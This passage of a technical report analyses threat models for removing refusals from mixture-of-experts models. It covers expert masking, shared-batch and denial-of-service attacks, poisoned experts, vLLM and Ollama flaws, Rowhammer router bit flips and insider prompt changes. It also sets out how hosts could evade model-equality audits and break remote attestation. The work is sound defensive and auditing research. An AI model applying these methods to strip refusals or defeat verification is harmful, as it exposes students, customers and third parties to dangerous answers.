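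where B is the number of requests, L is their length in tokens, N is the number of experts, and γ is the average number of experts per token. With two requests of four tokens each, four experts and γ = 1, each expert accepts two tokens. If an attacker's request fills both places in expert 1, a token from the other customer's request misses that expert and continues to the next layer without its contribution. For that token, the effect resembles a mask, and a stranger has imposed it by sending text.

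In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) demonstrated the idea with a toy experiment. They modified Mixtral so that its experts had limited capacity, then built requests that made the model answer another user's arithmetic prompt wrongly when they shared a batch with it. The attack failed against Mixtral's default configuration. They acknowledge that an attacker can't always expect to share a batch with a chosen victim, so they also tried the same requests alongside other arithmetic prompts. Only one of those answers became wrong, and they call the result anecdotal.

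Yona and colleagues went further and recovered the text of another user's prompt. They used only the first two layers of Mixtral and changed the routing so that each expert picks its tokens, instead of each token going to its highest-scoring experts. When the attacker correctly guesses the victim's next token, the guessed token and the real one tie for the last place in an expert, and their order in the batch determines which one gets it. To test a guess, the attacker swaps the order and checks whether his own output changes.

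Yona and colleagues' attack fully recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, one character at a time, using up to about 100 queries per character on average. But the attacker needed a copy of the model, control over where requests sat in the batch, and the victim's prompt in the same batch repeatedly. The researchers also rounded some of the model's internal values to make ties more likely. Working out which experts processed a token can require checking every combination of experts, which means 65,536 combinations for two layers of eight experts and 2²⁵⁶ for all 32 layers of Mixtral. They say the attack isn't currently feasible against real systems.

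Both attacks need the host to mix customers in a batch and to use routing in which one customer's tokens can displace another's. A host can rule them out by keeping different customers' requests independent. Neither experiment tried to remove refusals. An attacker could in principle use filler text to crowd his own harmful request out of the refusal experts, but he would have to do this in many layers at once, and these experiments don't show that he could.

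### Overloading a few experts

Without a capacity limit, experts process every token routed to them, but some can become overloaded. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a denial-of-service attack that exploits this overload to make a service slow or unavailable. Large deployments often spread a model's experts over several graphics processors (GPUs). Each layer has to wait for the slowest GPU, so a batch whose tokens mostly go to a few experts can leave the other GPUs idle.

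Highly repetitive text has this effect because the router gives near-identical tokens near-identical scores. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate or any knowledge of the model. The answer doesn't matter to the attack either, because the delay comes before the model writes its first token.

The worst possible imbalance is

$$\frac{\min(k, E_d)}{k / D}$$

where D is the number of GPUs, E_d is the number of experts on each, and k is the number of experts that run per token. GPT-OSS-20B on eight GPUs has four experts on each and runs four per token. If all four chosen experts sit on the same GPU, it does eight times its fair share of the work. An attacker can rarely achieve this, since he controls neither which experts attract his text nor which GPU holds them.

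On eight GPUs of their own, Huang and colleagues measured how much longer users waited for the first token of an answer:

| Model | Half the requests are attacks | All the requests are attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8% longer | 20% longer |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12% longer | 22% longer |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 61% longer | 148% longer |

The second column describes ordinary users whose requests share a batch with the attacker's. When attacks fill a whole batch, they harm the users waiting behind it. Spreading a model over more GPUs makes the problem worse. With 32 GPUs, the worst-case delay for Qwen3-30B-A3B rises from 22% to 115%.

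Huang and colleagues also sent long repetitive prompts to commercial services running eight models. The first token took at least 1.5 to 4.7 times as long to arrive as it did for normal prompts of the same length, depending on the model. They sent requests slowly to avoid disrupting anyone, so they measured only the delay to their own requests. On GPT-OSS-20B, the wait rose from 1.7 to 6.2 seconds, a far larger increase than the 20% on their own servers. The provider may spread the model over more GPUs, or something other than routing may account for part of the delay.

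RepetitionCurse is the most practical of the shared-batch attacks because it needs only an account and ordinary text. It threatens the service's availability but doesn't affect the model's refusals. A host can reduce the damage by using fewer GPUs per copy of the model. It can also spread the experts that receive repetitive text across different GPUs, although this doesn't help much for models that run only one or two experts per token.

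### What carries over to masking

Fei and colleagues tested masking and text prompts on Qwen1.5-MoE with the same questions and judge, so the results can be compared directly. When they masked the experts that their method picks out, the model answered 62.0% of AdvBench requests and 76.7% of StrongREJECT requests harmfully. With prompts that aimed only at routing, the rates were 36.0% and 21.7%. Changing the routing through text can therefore reproduce only part of a mask's effect. The full attack produced more harmful answers than masking on both sets only because its prompts also aimed for a compliant answer.

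A success rate measured with masks is therefore a poor estimate of what an outsider can do. On GPT-OSS-20B, the growing mask reached a success rate of 86.3%, while Misrouter reached at most 24.0%. The two tests used different judges and questions, but Misrouter's results don't support quoting 86.3% as a risk from students.

The lists of important experts don't carry over unchanged either. Fei and colleagues began with GateBreaker's method of finding refusal experts, which looks at activity on harmful requests, but masking the experts chosen by that signal alone gave only 14.0% on AdvBench. RouteHijack also did much better once it stopped choosing experts by their activity on prompts. The general finding that some experts matter more than others for refusals does carry over, and it gives an attacker who can only send text a target.

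The shared-batch experiments provide little evidence about masking, because they produce wrong answers, leaked prompts and delays. The school-software firm should ask its host about those problems separately, including whether experts have a capacity limit and whether the host puts different customers' requests in the same batch. To learn whether students can get around refusals, the firm could have testers prepare prompts using the public GPT-OSS-20B weights and send them through the finished homework helper, with its instructions and filters in place.

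## Check whether an outsider can become an insider

A student can't mask experts by typing, but he could if he broke into the host's server. He would then have the same access as the host's engineer, so the masking results for GPT-OSS-20B would apply to him. Papers on routing attacks often rely on this possibility without examining it. Wu and colleagues, for instance, justify their adversary's access to a compromised server with the words "insider or supply chain attacks".

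An outsider could become an insider in several ways, and evidence that one is realistic does little to show that the others are. For each, it helps to ask whether anyone has used it or shown that it works, what access it gives, and what the intruder would most likely do next. The claim that intruders change the routing once inside needs its own evidence, beyond proof that people break into AI servers.

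### Flaws in serving software

Hosting companies often run models with ready-made serving software such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program. A flaw in that program can let an ordinary customer run code on the server. In November 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz warned of such a flaw in the part of vLLM that accepts embeddings in place of text. *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2025) quotes their warning that any user with API access could potentially run code in the vLLM process. Such code can overwrite router scores, so this flaw could give a customer all the access that expert masking requires.

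In February 2026, the US government's National Vulnerability Database described another vLLM flaw, *CVE-2026-22778*, in which certain invalid images made vLLM return an error message that revealed a memory address. An outsider could combine this with a second flaw, in an image decoder, to run code on the server. GPT-OSS-20B accepts only text, so a server running only that model would probably not have been exposed. Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed the problem.

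Attackers exploit flaws in this kind of software. The Hacker News (2026) reports attacks on LMDeploy, another serving program, less than 13 hours after a flaw in it was disclosed. The flaw exposed sensitive data and the operator's internal network. It didn't directly let an intruder run code, though credentials stolen this way might have given the intruder further access.

Attackers have also targeted LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models from many providers. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* describes a flaw that lets attackers run commands on the gateway. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw. CISA's 2 September list of seven exploited flaws again included LiteLLM, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target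 AI Infrastructure* (2026).

Breaking into a gateway doesn't give an intruder control of the model's routing when the model runs on another machine. The intruder could copy keys and conversations or reword every request, but couldn't change a router score. Anyone who cites attacks on "AI infrastructure" to support a masking threat model should therefore check which machine the attackers reached.

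An intruder who does get into the serving process can mask experts, but he can also do many other things. Which of them suits him depends on what he wants:

| The intruder's goal | A simpler way to reach it | What masking would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers for himself | Download a model without refusals | Nothing, and he needn't break in |
| Free computing power | Run his own programs on the server | Nothing |
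| Customers' conversations or keys | Copy them | Nothing |
| A particular message in students' answers | Add hidden instructions to every request | Little, since a mask doesn't choose what the model writes |
| Harmful answers to students who ask for them | Swap the weights or remove the refusal direction | Possibly a change that the host is less likely to notice |

Masking is a realistic option only in the last row, where hidden instructions might not overcome the model's refusals and a host that checks its weights files could detect a swap. Even then, the intruder would have to prefer masking to removing the refusal direction during the forward pass, which also leaves the file unchanged.

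### Servers left open to the internet

Some operators leave their servers open, so a stranger doesn't need to find a flaw. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, accepts requests only from the same machine by default. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, notes that changing a single setting exposes an Ollama server to the internet.

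Counts of exposed Ollama servers vary widely. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted the servers visible on one day and then tried to exclude honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports a later estimate from the security company Cyera.

| Source | What it counted | Servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
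| Censys | All apparent Ollama servers on one day in September 2025 | 21,100 |
| Censys | The same, without likely honeypots | 10,600 |
| Censys | Those that answered at least one of two test prompts | 1,500 |
| SentinelLABS | Every distinct server seen over 293 days | 175,108 |
| Cyera | Estimated number exposed in May 2026 | About 300,000 |

These figures measure different things, so they don't show an increase from 1,500 to 300,000. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the servers in its data only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. That core is a better estimate of how many servers an attacker could return to than the total is.

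An open server normally gives a stranger the same access as a customer, with no account needed. He can send prompts but can't run code inside the serving process. SentinelLABS expects intruders to use such servers for free computation, for example to write spam or phishing messages. Almost half of the servers offer models that can call outside tools, which could let a stranger reach private files or other systems through prompts alone.

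Expert masking would be useless on many of these servers, even for someone with deeper access, because the three most common model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, consist mostly of dense models with no experts to mask. At least 201 servers already had standard "uncensored" prompts instructing the model to drop its restrictions. Their operators had tried to get the same effect as a routing attack with a prompt alone, although the study didn't measure how well those prompts worked.

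NewMaxx describes an Ollama flaw that let strangers read the server's memory, including keys, hidden instructions and other users' conversations. It had a CVSS severity score of 9.1 out of 10 but did not let them change a model. A flaw can therefore be severe without supporting a threat model that requires write access.

### Poisoned experts

A supply-chain attacker tampers with something that the host will later install. *MOEVIL* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2025) studies this attack on mixture-of-experts models that a company assembles from existing ones. The company downloads several models fine-tuned for different subjects, turns their feed-forward networks into experts, and trains a new router to choose among them. The adversary publishes one of the downloaded models and never accesses the company's systems.

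The attacker faces two obstacles. The safe experts dilute the poisoned one's contribution, and the router learns from ordinary tasks, which don't particularly train it to pick the poisoned expert for harmful requests. To overcome the dilution, MoEvil trains the poisoned expert to prefer harmful answers to refusals. To get that expert picked, it makes the model's internal values at the start of a harmful answer resemble those for an answer to a mathematics problem. The router learns to send mathematics to this expert and then tends to send it the harmful openings too. After a harmful opening, the rest of the answer usually follows, as with prefilling.

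Kim and colleagues built two such models, based on Llama and Qwen, each with four experts, two of which ran per token. They measured harmfulness as the attack success rate on 520 AdvBench requests, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge.

| How the mathematics expert was trained | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No poisoning | 0.58 | 2.50 |
| To prefer harmful answers to refusals | 0.77 | 6.15 |
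| On examples of harmful answers | 51.92 | 35.19 |
| MoEvil | 79.42 | 64.04 |
| MoEvil, with the poisoned model used alone | 96.54 | 98.27 |

Routing matters to this adversary because the poisoned Llama model in the second row scored 96.73 on its own but had almost no effect as one expert among four. MoEvil scores 27.5 points higher than plain training on harmful answers for Llama, and 28.9 points higher for Qwen. That is a real gain for someone who can supply only one expert, because he can't retrain the others, change the router or swap the finished model. Judging by the last row, anyone who could supply the whole model would do better without MoEvil's routing trick.

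The poisoned expert loses influence as the company adds safe ones. The Llama score falls to 54.62 with six experts instead of four, and to 32.88 with four experts when only one runs per token. The homework helper's host doesn't face this attack, because OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20B as a finished model.

A company that does assemble its own model has a good chance of noticing the poisoning. The poisoned model answers plain harmful requests without a secret trigger, so running AdvBench on it before assembly would reveal the problem. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that checking every expert could be a fundamental solution, but point out that rejecting all the unsafe ones would mean giving up some capable models. They found that further safety training on the finished model countered one poisoned expert even when it changed only the router, but largely failed against two or more unless it also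 changed some of the experts.

MoEvil demonstrates a routing attack through the supply chain, but only in the laboratory. The researchers acted as both the poisoner and the company, and they didn't show that any real company had installed a poisoned expert.

### Model files that run code

Supply-chain attackers can also hide program code in a model repository, the collection of files that a host downloads. Some models need custom code to run, so vLLM has a setting that controls whether it runs code from the repository. In 2026, several flaws let code run despite this protection.

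NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* describes one in which vLLM loaded such code without checking the setting. The code ran when the server started, before it handled any requests. The attacker therefore didn't need an account, but did need to influence which repository the server loaded or what that repository contained. Version 0.14.0 fixed the flaw.

The other two flaws had narrower conditions. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* concerns two model families for which vLLM ignored an operator's explicit instruction not to trust the repository's code. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a security check that stopped working when the operator ran Python in a non-default optimised mode. These flaws show that a "supply chain" attacker can gain full control of a server if its operator loads a repository the attacker controls.

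An attacker who supplies the model would have little use for a mask, because he chooses all of the model's weights, including the router's, and can train the refusals out before publishing it. If the repository can also run code, he can copy the host's data or take over the server. To attack the homework helper this way, he would have to alter the host's copy of GPT-OSS-20B or persuade the host to install a different version. Checking the weights against OpenAI's original would catch a changed router but might miss a malicious program file stored with them, so the host needs to check the whole repository.

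### Bit flips in shared hardware

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in closely packed rows. Reading one row repeatedly can make charge leak from cells in neighbouring rows until a bit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Rowhammer attacks use this effect to change data that the attacker's program has no permission to write.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate NVIDIA graphics processor. They produced eight flips on an A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. A single flip lowered the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. One bit can do this much damage because, in the 16-bit format they attacked, flipping the most significant bit of a number's exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768.

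The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, and the attacker's and victim's data have to be in the same memory bank, a section of the memory chip. Some cloud services make this possible by letting customers take turns on one GPU. A host that gives each customer a separate GPU prevents this version of the attack. GPUHammer also assumed that error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, was off. The experiment covered only GDDR6 memory, while large server GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use a different type.

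By September 2026, the attack had become much stronger. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced 114,488 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence, but with it on, the attack still caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until someone reset it. The researchers also gained administrator control of a machine with error correction on.

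An attacker who can cause more flips can still change only a small fraction of the bits in memory. A gigabyte contains about 8.6 billion bits, and even at GPUThor's rate on the A6000, only about one in 75,000 can flip. To change a particular weight, the attacker has to get the victim's software to store it where one of those bits is.

*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a routing attack by this path. The researchers looked for experts that help a model end its answer and for router bits that would stop those experts from running. They aimed to make answers longer and so raise the bills of customers who pay per token. They didn't try to remove refusals.

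GPT-OSS-20B is an especially easy target for this method because its router adds a stored number, called a bias, to each expert's score. Flipping the right bit can make the bias so low that the router no longer selects the expert. With 25 experts suppressed, the answers grew by 177% to 556% across four tests. An ordinary mask on the same experts produced the same increases, as expected if the flips excluded them completely.

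The flips were less precise on models without biases. The researchers needed three flips per expert, or 111 for the 37 experts they targeted in Mixtral. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, flips aimed at six experts cut accuracy on a sentiment test from 91.9% to 2.0%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the attack largely preserves meaning.

All of these changes took place in software. Groundhog states that it gives "no end-to-end hardware demonstration", so it hasn't shown that anyone could flip the chosen bits in a running model's memory. Removing refusals could take far more flips. The fixed mask that succeeded on 59.7% of harmful requests to GPT-OSS-20B covered about 140 experts, each with its own bias, so reproducing it would take at least one flip per expert, each at an exact position.

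An intruder who can use Rowhammer could instead gain administrator control, as GPUThor does, by corrupting the tables that tell the GPU which memory each program may use. That takes far fewer well-placed flips than 140, and he could then install any mask as ordinary code. By Chen's test, flipping the router's bits directly adds nothing for him unless something stops him from taking control this way. If he only wants to disrupt the service, he can crash the GPU without finding any particular weight.

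### Insiders and stolen weights

The host's engineer doesn't need to exploit a flaw or plant a poisoned file. The best-known public case of someone misusing this kind of access involved a prompt. In May 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the instructions Grok received when replying to posts on X. The change bypassed the company's review process and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

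The Grok case shows that a person can change a live AI service without approval. It isn't evidence of tampering with the model's internals, because a few lines of text were enough to make the change. A mask can weaken refusals but can't make a model bring up a chosen subject, so it would have been a poor tool here. Grok's replies were also public, which made the change easy to notice. If an insider used a mask to make the homework helper answer dangerous questions, the change would show up only in the conversations of students who asked them. How quickly people noticed Grok's behaviour therefore isn't a good guide to how long a mask might last.

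Theft gives a different kind of access. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the security of a model's weights and proposes five levels of protection. It mainly addresses the risk of someone copying the weights of an advanced closed model. Nobody needs to steal the weights of GPT-OSS-20B, because OpenAI gives them away.

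A thief who copies a closed model is in the same position as the student with a laptop, and changing his copy doesn't affect the developer's customers. He could use the stolen weights to prepare prompts for attacking the live service, as Misrouter does with a public model. Because he could test the prompts on the exact model, he wouldn't have to rely on an attack carrying over from a similar one. This would make text attacks on the service more dangerous, but masking the live model would still require a separate break-in.

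None of these incidents or experiments involved someone breaking into a live service and masking its experts. MoEvil steers routing in a model that its authors assembled, and Groundhog flips bits only in software. This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a company that found a mask might not disclose it. But an author who writes "insider or supply chain" is so far combining two separate findings, that people can get into these systems and that masks work in the laboratory.

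## Decide who is harmed when the deployer is the adversary

A host that wants to remove a model's refusals can do so without anyone breaking into the server. Suppose the engineer's manager orders her to mask a set of experts in GPT-OSS-20B, and the company keeps selling the service under the same name. By Chen's test, the mask gives the company no new powers. The company also hasn't crossed its own trust boundary, since it decides who may change its servers.

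As the school-software firm sees it, though, nobody at the host is allowed to secretly change the model the firm pays for. Chen's test doesn't cover what an attacker can do to other people with the powers he already has. Masking needs full control of the server, which may reassure the host, but it can't reassure the host's customers when the host is the attacker, because the host already has that control.

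A threat model for a hostile deployer therefore has to name who depends on the deployer and for what. It also shouldn't tie the harm to one technique, because the firm loses the same protection whether the host masks experts, loads an uncensored version or adds a hidden instruction to every request. If a check caught only masking, the host could easily switch to either of the other two methods.

### A different model under the same name

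Most of the evidence about what hosts really serve concerns cost, not refusals. A host can save money by serving a smaller model under the original name, or by quantising the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for such changes that needs only the host's answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. In simplified form, the distance is

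$$D = E[k(a, a')] + E[k(b, b')] - 2\,E[k(a, b)]$$

Here a and a′ are two answers from the trusted copy, b and b′ are two from the host, k counts the positions where two answers have the same token, and E is the average over many pairs.

Suppose a prompt allows only the answers "No" and "Sure". The trusted copy picks "No" 90% of the time and the host's copy picks it 60% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match 82% of the time, two from the host's copy match 52%, and one from each match 58%. The distance between the copies is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18, and it would be zero if they were the same. To see whether chance could explain a distance that large, the tester computes the distance between many pairs of samples from the trusted copy.

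With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of quantised and watermarked models while allowing false alarms on 5% of honest ones. It also detected a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples more than half the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on commercial hosts. Later audits used other methods. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of closed models, which had supplied the results in 187 academic papers. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identified models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound".

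| Audit | What it covered | What it found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints at nine hosts, serving four Llama models | 11 differed from Meta's published weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers | 11 failed identification and 3 more deviated substantially |
| Parikh | 96 endpoints serving 13 open models, reached through the OpenRouter marketplace | 4 didn't match the model they claimed to be |

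(An endpoint is one model as offered by one host.)

The two audits looked for different things, so these rates don't show that hosts became more honest between 2024 and 2026. Gao and colleagues checked whether a host's answers had the same distribution as the original model's. Parikh checked which of 94 known models the answers most resembled, so a lightly quantised Llama could fail the first audit and pass the second. When Parikh compared each of the 96 endpoints with other hosts of the same model, 22 stood out.

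A mismatch also doesn't prove fraud. One of Parikh's four endpoints served Google's Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick, and it even introduced itself as Gemma 4. Another behaved like the claimed model with its reasoning turned off. The other two remain unexplained, and one of those was the developer's own service. In the 2024 audit, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but the test can't tell whether Perplexity meant it to be. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited hosts, which passed every test. He and his co-authors say they told no host about the work before publishing it.)

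The resellers provide the closest evidence on safety. Zhang and colleagues found that harmfulness scores were well below those of the official service at some reseller endpoints and almost twice as high at others. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Customers weren't getting what they had paid for, but this isn't evidence that anyone removed refusals on purpose.

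### How a host can pass an audit

A dishonest host can mix answers from the real model with answers from a substitute. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied Gao and colleagues' test to answers from a Llama model mixed with answers from its 8-bit version. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest host. Other methods were no better at spotting quantisation. Text classifiers trained on 10,000 answers were right only about half the time. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, because hosts' answers never exactly matched those of a local copy, even with randomness turned off.

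The host can also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) distinguishes dishonest hosts that ignore audits, hosts that filter out known test prompts, and hosts that imitate the genuine model's answers. Filtering is a particular problem for the cheapest tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 250 requests that costs less than five US cents. It repeatedly asks the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Few students send a homework helper hundreds of requests like that, so the host could recognise the audit.

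### Testing for missing refusals

The school-software firm can look for missing refusals more directly by sending harmful test requests to the host and counting the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests an auditor needs:

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

Here ε is the share of requests the host tampers with, q is the chance that a tampered request shows detectable signs of it, and δ is the risk the auditor will accept of missing the tampering.

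The fixed mask on GPT-OSS-20B made the model answer 59.7% of harmful requests. At that rate, the firm needs about 5 requests for a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer if the host masks every request, and about 25 if the host masks a random fifth of them. But one harmful answer doesn't prove that the host is masking, because the untouched model answers 1.6% of such requests. Over 25 requests, about a third of honest hosts would produce at least one. The firm would do better to send a few hundred requests and compare the number of harmful answers with the number from its own copy of the model.

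Filtering out test requests is harder for the host here than in an ordinary audit. If it wants people to get harmful answers, it can't easily refuse the tests, because they look just like the requests it wants to serve. It could still hide the harmful answers from certain accounts, so the firm should test from the account its students' questions go through.

A host can also remove refusals with hidden instructions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that compares the host's answers with those of a local copy of the model. It detected secretly added jailbreak prompts better than two rival tests in all six combinations of two models and three prompts. The test is worse at telling a jailbreak from a harmless addition. Parikh cites later work in which it rejected 53% of honest models that merely had an extra prompt.

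Instructions that a host adds can also show up on the bill as extra input tokens. When Parikh sent identical messages to different hosts, 19 of 95 endpoints charged for more input tokens than other hosts of the same model. Most of the 19 still matched the advertised model. A mask adds no tokens, so a customer who checked only the bill would miss it.

### Rerunning the host's answers

*DiFR* (2025) describes how a customer can check the host's real answers instead of sending special test prompts. The host generates each answer with an agreed random seed, the number that determines all the random draws. The customer then runs the answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the copy would have chosen each token with that seed. Even when the host is honest, tokens will occasionally differ because different hardware rounds numbers differently, but they differ more often if the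 model has been changed.

The method separates 4-bit models from originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. A second version needs only two tokens, but the host has to send compressed fingerprints of the model's activations along with the answer. The reported results cover quantisation, sampling errors and simulated bugs, but not masked experts. The method would probably detect a large mask such as the one that lowered GPT-OSS-20B's science scores, which must change many ordinary answers too.

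The host can't know in advance which answers the customer will check, so it can't reserve the genuine model for audits. The school-software firm could run these checks with GPT-OSS-20B because its weights are public. Customers of a closed model have no copy to compare with, and the host has to agree to use the seed with either kind of model.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation gives the customer evidence about the software itself. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that protects a program from everything else on the machine, including the owner's operating system. For a language model, it works roughly like this:

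1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor computes a hash of the machine's initial code and configuration. A hash is a short string that changes if anything in the input changes, and this one is known as the measurement.
2. The initial code checks the rest of the disk, which holds the serving software. In Cai and colleagues' design, the expected hash of the disk is part of the start-up command, which the processor has already measured.
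3. The serving software hashes the model's weights as it loads them and adds the result to the evidence. *Attestable Audit* (2026) points out that a customer can trust this hash only because he has already verified the software that computed it.
4. The customer sends a random number. The processor puts the number and the measurement in a report and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The number prevents the host from replaying an old report. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
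5. The customer checks the signatures, the random number and the hashes, and makes sure that his encrypted connection ends inside the protected machine.

The processor signs and the customer checks, so neither step depends on the host's honesty. Anyone can compute the correct hash for GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI's files. For a closed model, unless the developer publishes the hash, a customer can only confirm that the same model name always comes with the same hash. The slowdown is modest. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model with 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced total output by about 3% and increased the time to the first token by 16%.

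### Whether a change to the routing would show

The measurement covers what the machine loaded at the start, so whether it reveals a mask depends on when and how the host adds the mask.

| How the host changes the routing | Does the evidence change? |
| --- | --- |
| Edits the router's weights or the serving code before the start | Yes |
| Turns on a masking option that the approved code already contains | Only if the measurement covers that setting |
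| Runs its own code inside the protected machine after the start | Usually not |
| Overwrites the protected memory from outside | No, but the hardware should prevent it |

The engineer's simplest method, a few extra lines in the serving code, falls in the first row, so attestation would catch it. This assumes the customer knows what the approved code does. If the code accepts a list of experts to exclude, or lets an administrator log in and change the running program, the host can add a mask without altering the measurement. Someone has to read the source code to rule this out, so the serving software needs to be open.

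The third row also covers flaws like the one in vLLM that let customers run code on the server. A host could exploit such a flaw in its own approved software to add a mask, which the weights hash wouldn't detect. Even a change to the weights in memory could go undetected. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), for instance, describes a design in which the software hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the result for every later answer.

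*AttestLLM* (2025) comes closer to watching the running process. A protected timer regularly triggers checks of a few randomly chosen layers, and a monitor blocks the program if anyone modifies its memory pages, for example to replace part of the model. That should catch many ways of inserting a mask. But the system is designed for models on users' own devices, so a hosting company would have to build something similar for its servers and include it in the measurement.

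### Attacks on the protected hardware

The last row of the table holds only if the hardware's protections work, and since 2025 researchers have repeatedly broken them. Several of their attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. In 2025, KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which extracted sensitive data with an interposer costing less than 50 euros. In October of that year, TEE.fail extended such attacks to the newer DDR5 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail equipment cost under $1,000 and that the attack extracted secret signing keys from fully updated machines. With those keys, an attacker can run GPU work without any protection while making it appear protected.

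*DDRop*, an attack that De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. Encryption doesn't help, because old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel's system, the researchers switched a protected machine into debug mode and forged attestation reports. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attack uses a board that costs less than $200 and requires brief physical access and control of the server's software. A hosting company that owns its servers has both the access and the control.

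Other attacks don't need physical access.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What he gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TEE.fail (2025) | The server and its operating system | Signing keys, and so forged reports |
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of an AMD server's firmware | Access to protected memory, forged reports |
| DDRop (2026) | The server and its software | On Intel, control of the protected machine and forged reports |

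The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* says the second of these works every time. The attacker can turn on debug mode after the customer has checked the report, so a host could change the routing in a running process while the customer held a genuine report. AMD has issued firmware updates. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software-only attack, which extracts the secret behind the signing keys of an older AMD processor.

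Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as outside the threat model for these products. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that physical access is exactly what such hardware is supposed to withstand. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trade-off in which manufacturers gave up resistance to physical attack to keep overhead low. That trade-off suits a customer who worries about other tenants or a rogue administrator working remotely, but not the school-software firm if it distrusts a host with physical access to the hardware.

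Attestation is more convincing when one company runs the model and another owns the machines. If the host of the homework helper rents its servers from a large cloud provider, its engineer can't attach anything to the memory without the provider's help. The customer then has to know which data centre he is dealing with, and the attestation report may not identify it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research in which a client verified a genuine server but sent its data to a compromised one. None of the seven tested ways of tying the report to the connection prevented this.

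### What the host owes the developer

OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify it, so masking its experts doesn't in itself breach the licence. But the host may be breaking its contract with the school-software firm, and OpenAI may suffer if people blame its model for the answers. Zhang and colleagues describe how resold endpoints can also mislead research. If a reseller's endpoint is more harmful than the official one, a paper that relies on it will report attack success rates that nobody can reproduce on the real model.

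A developer who keeps his weights closed has more control. He can let a cloud company run the model on condition that it leaves the refusals in place, so removing them by any method would breach the contract. He could also encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine whose attestation report shows that it is running approved code. The host's engineer is then outside the trust boundary, and a masking attack that worked on such a machine would be a real security failure. Resellers may breach the developer's terms even if they serve the genuine model, because official terms forbid reselling access, as Zhang and colleagues note.

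### What safeguards on released weights can do for the public

The student with a laptop is both the deployer and the user, and he wants the refusals gone, so he deceives nobody. Audits and attestation can't help here because they depend on someone who wants the original model and checks that he is getting it. If the student uses the answers to hurt someone, the victim is a third party who never used the model.

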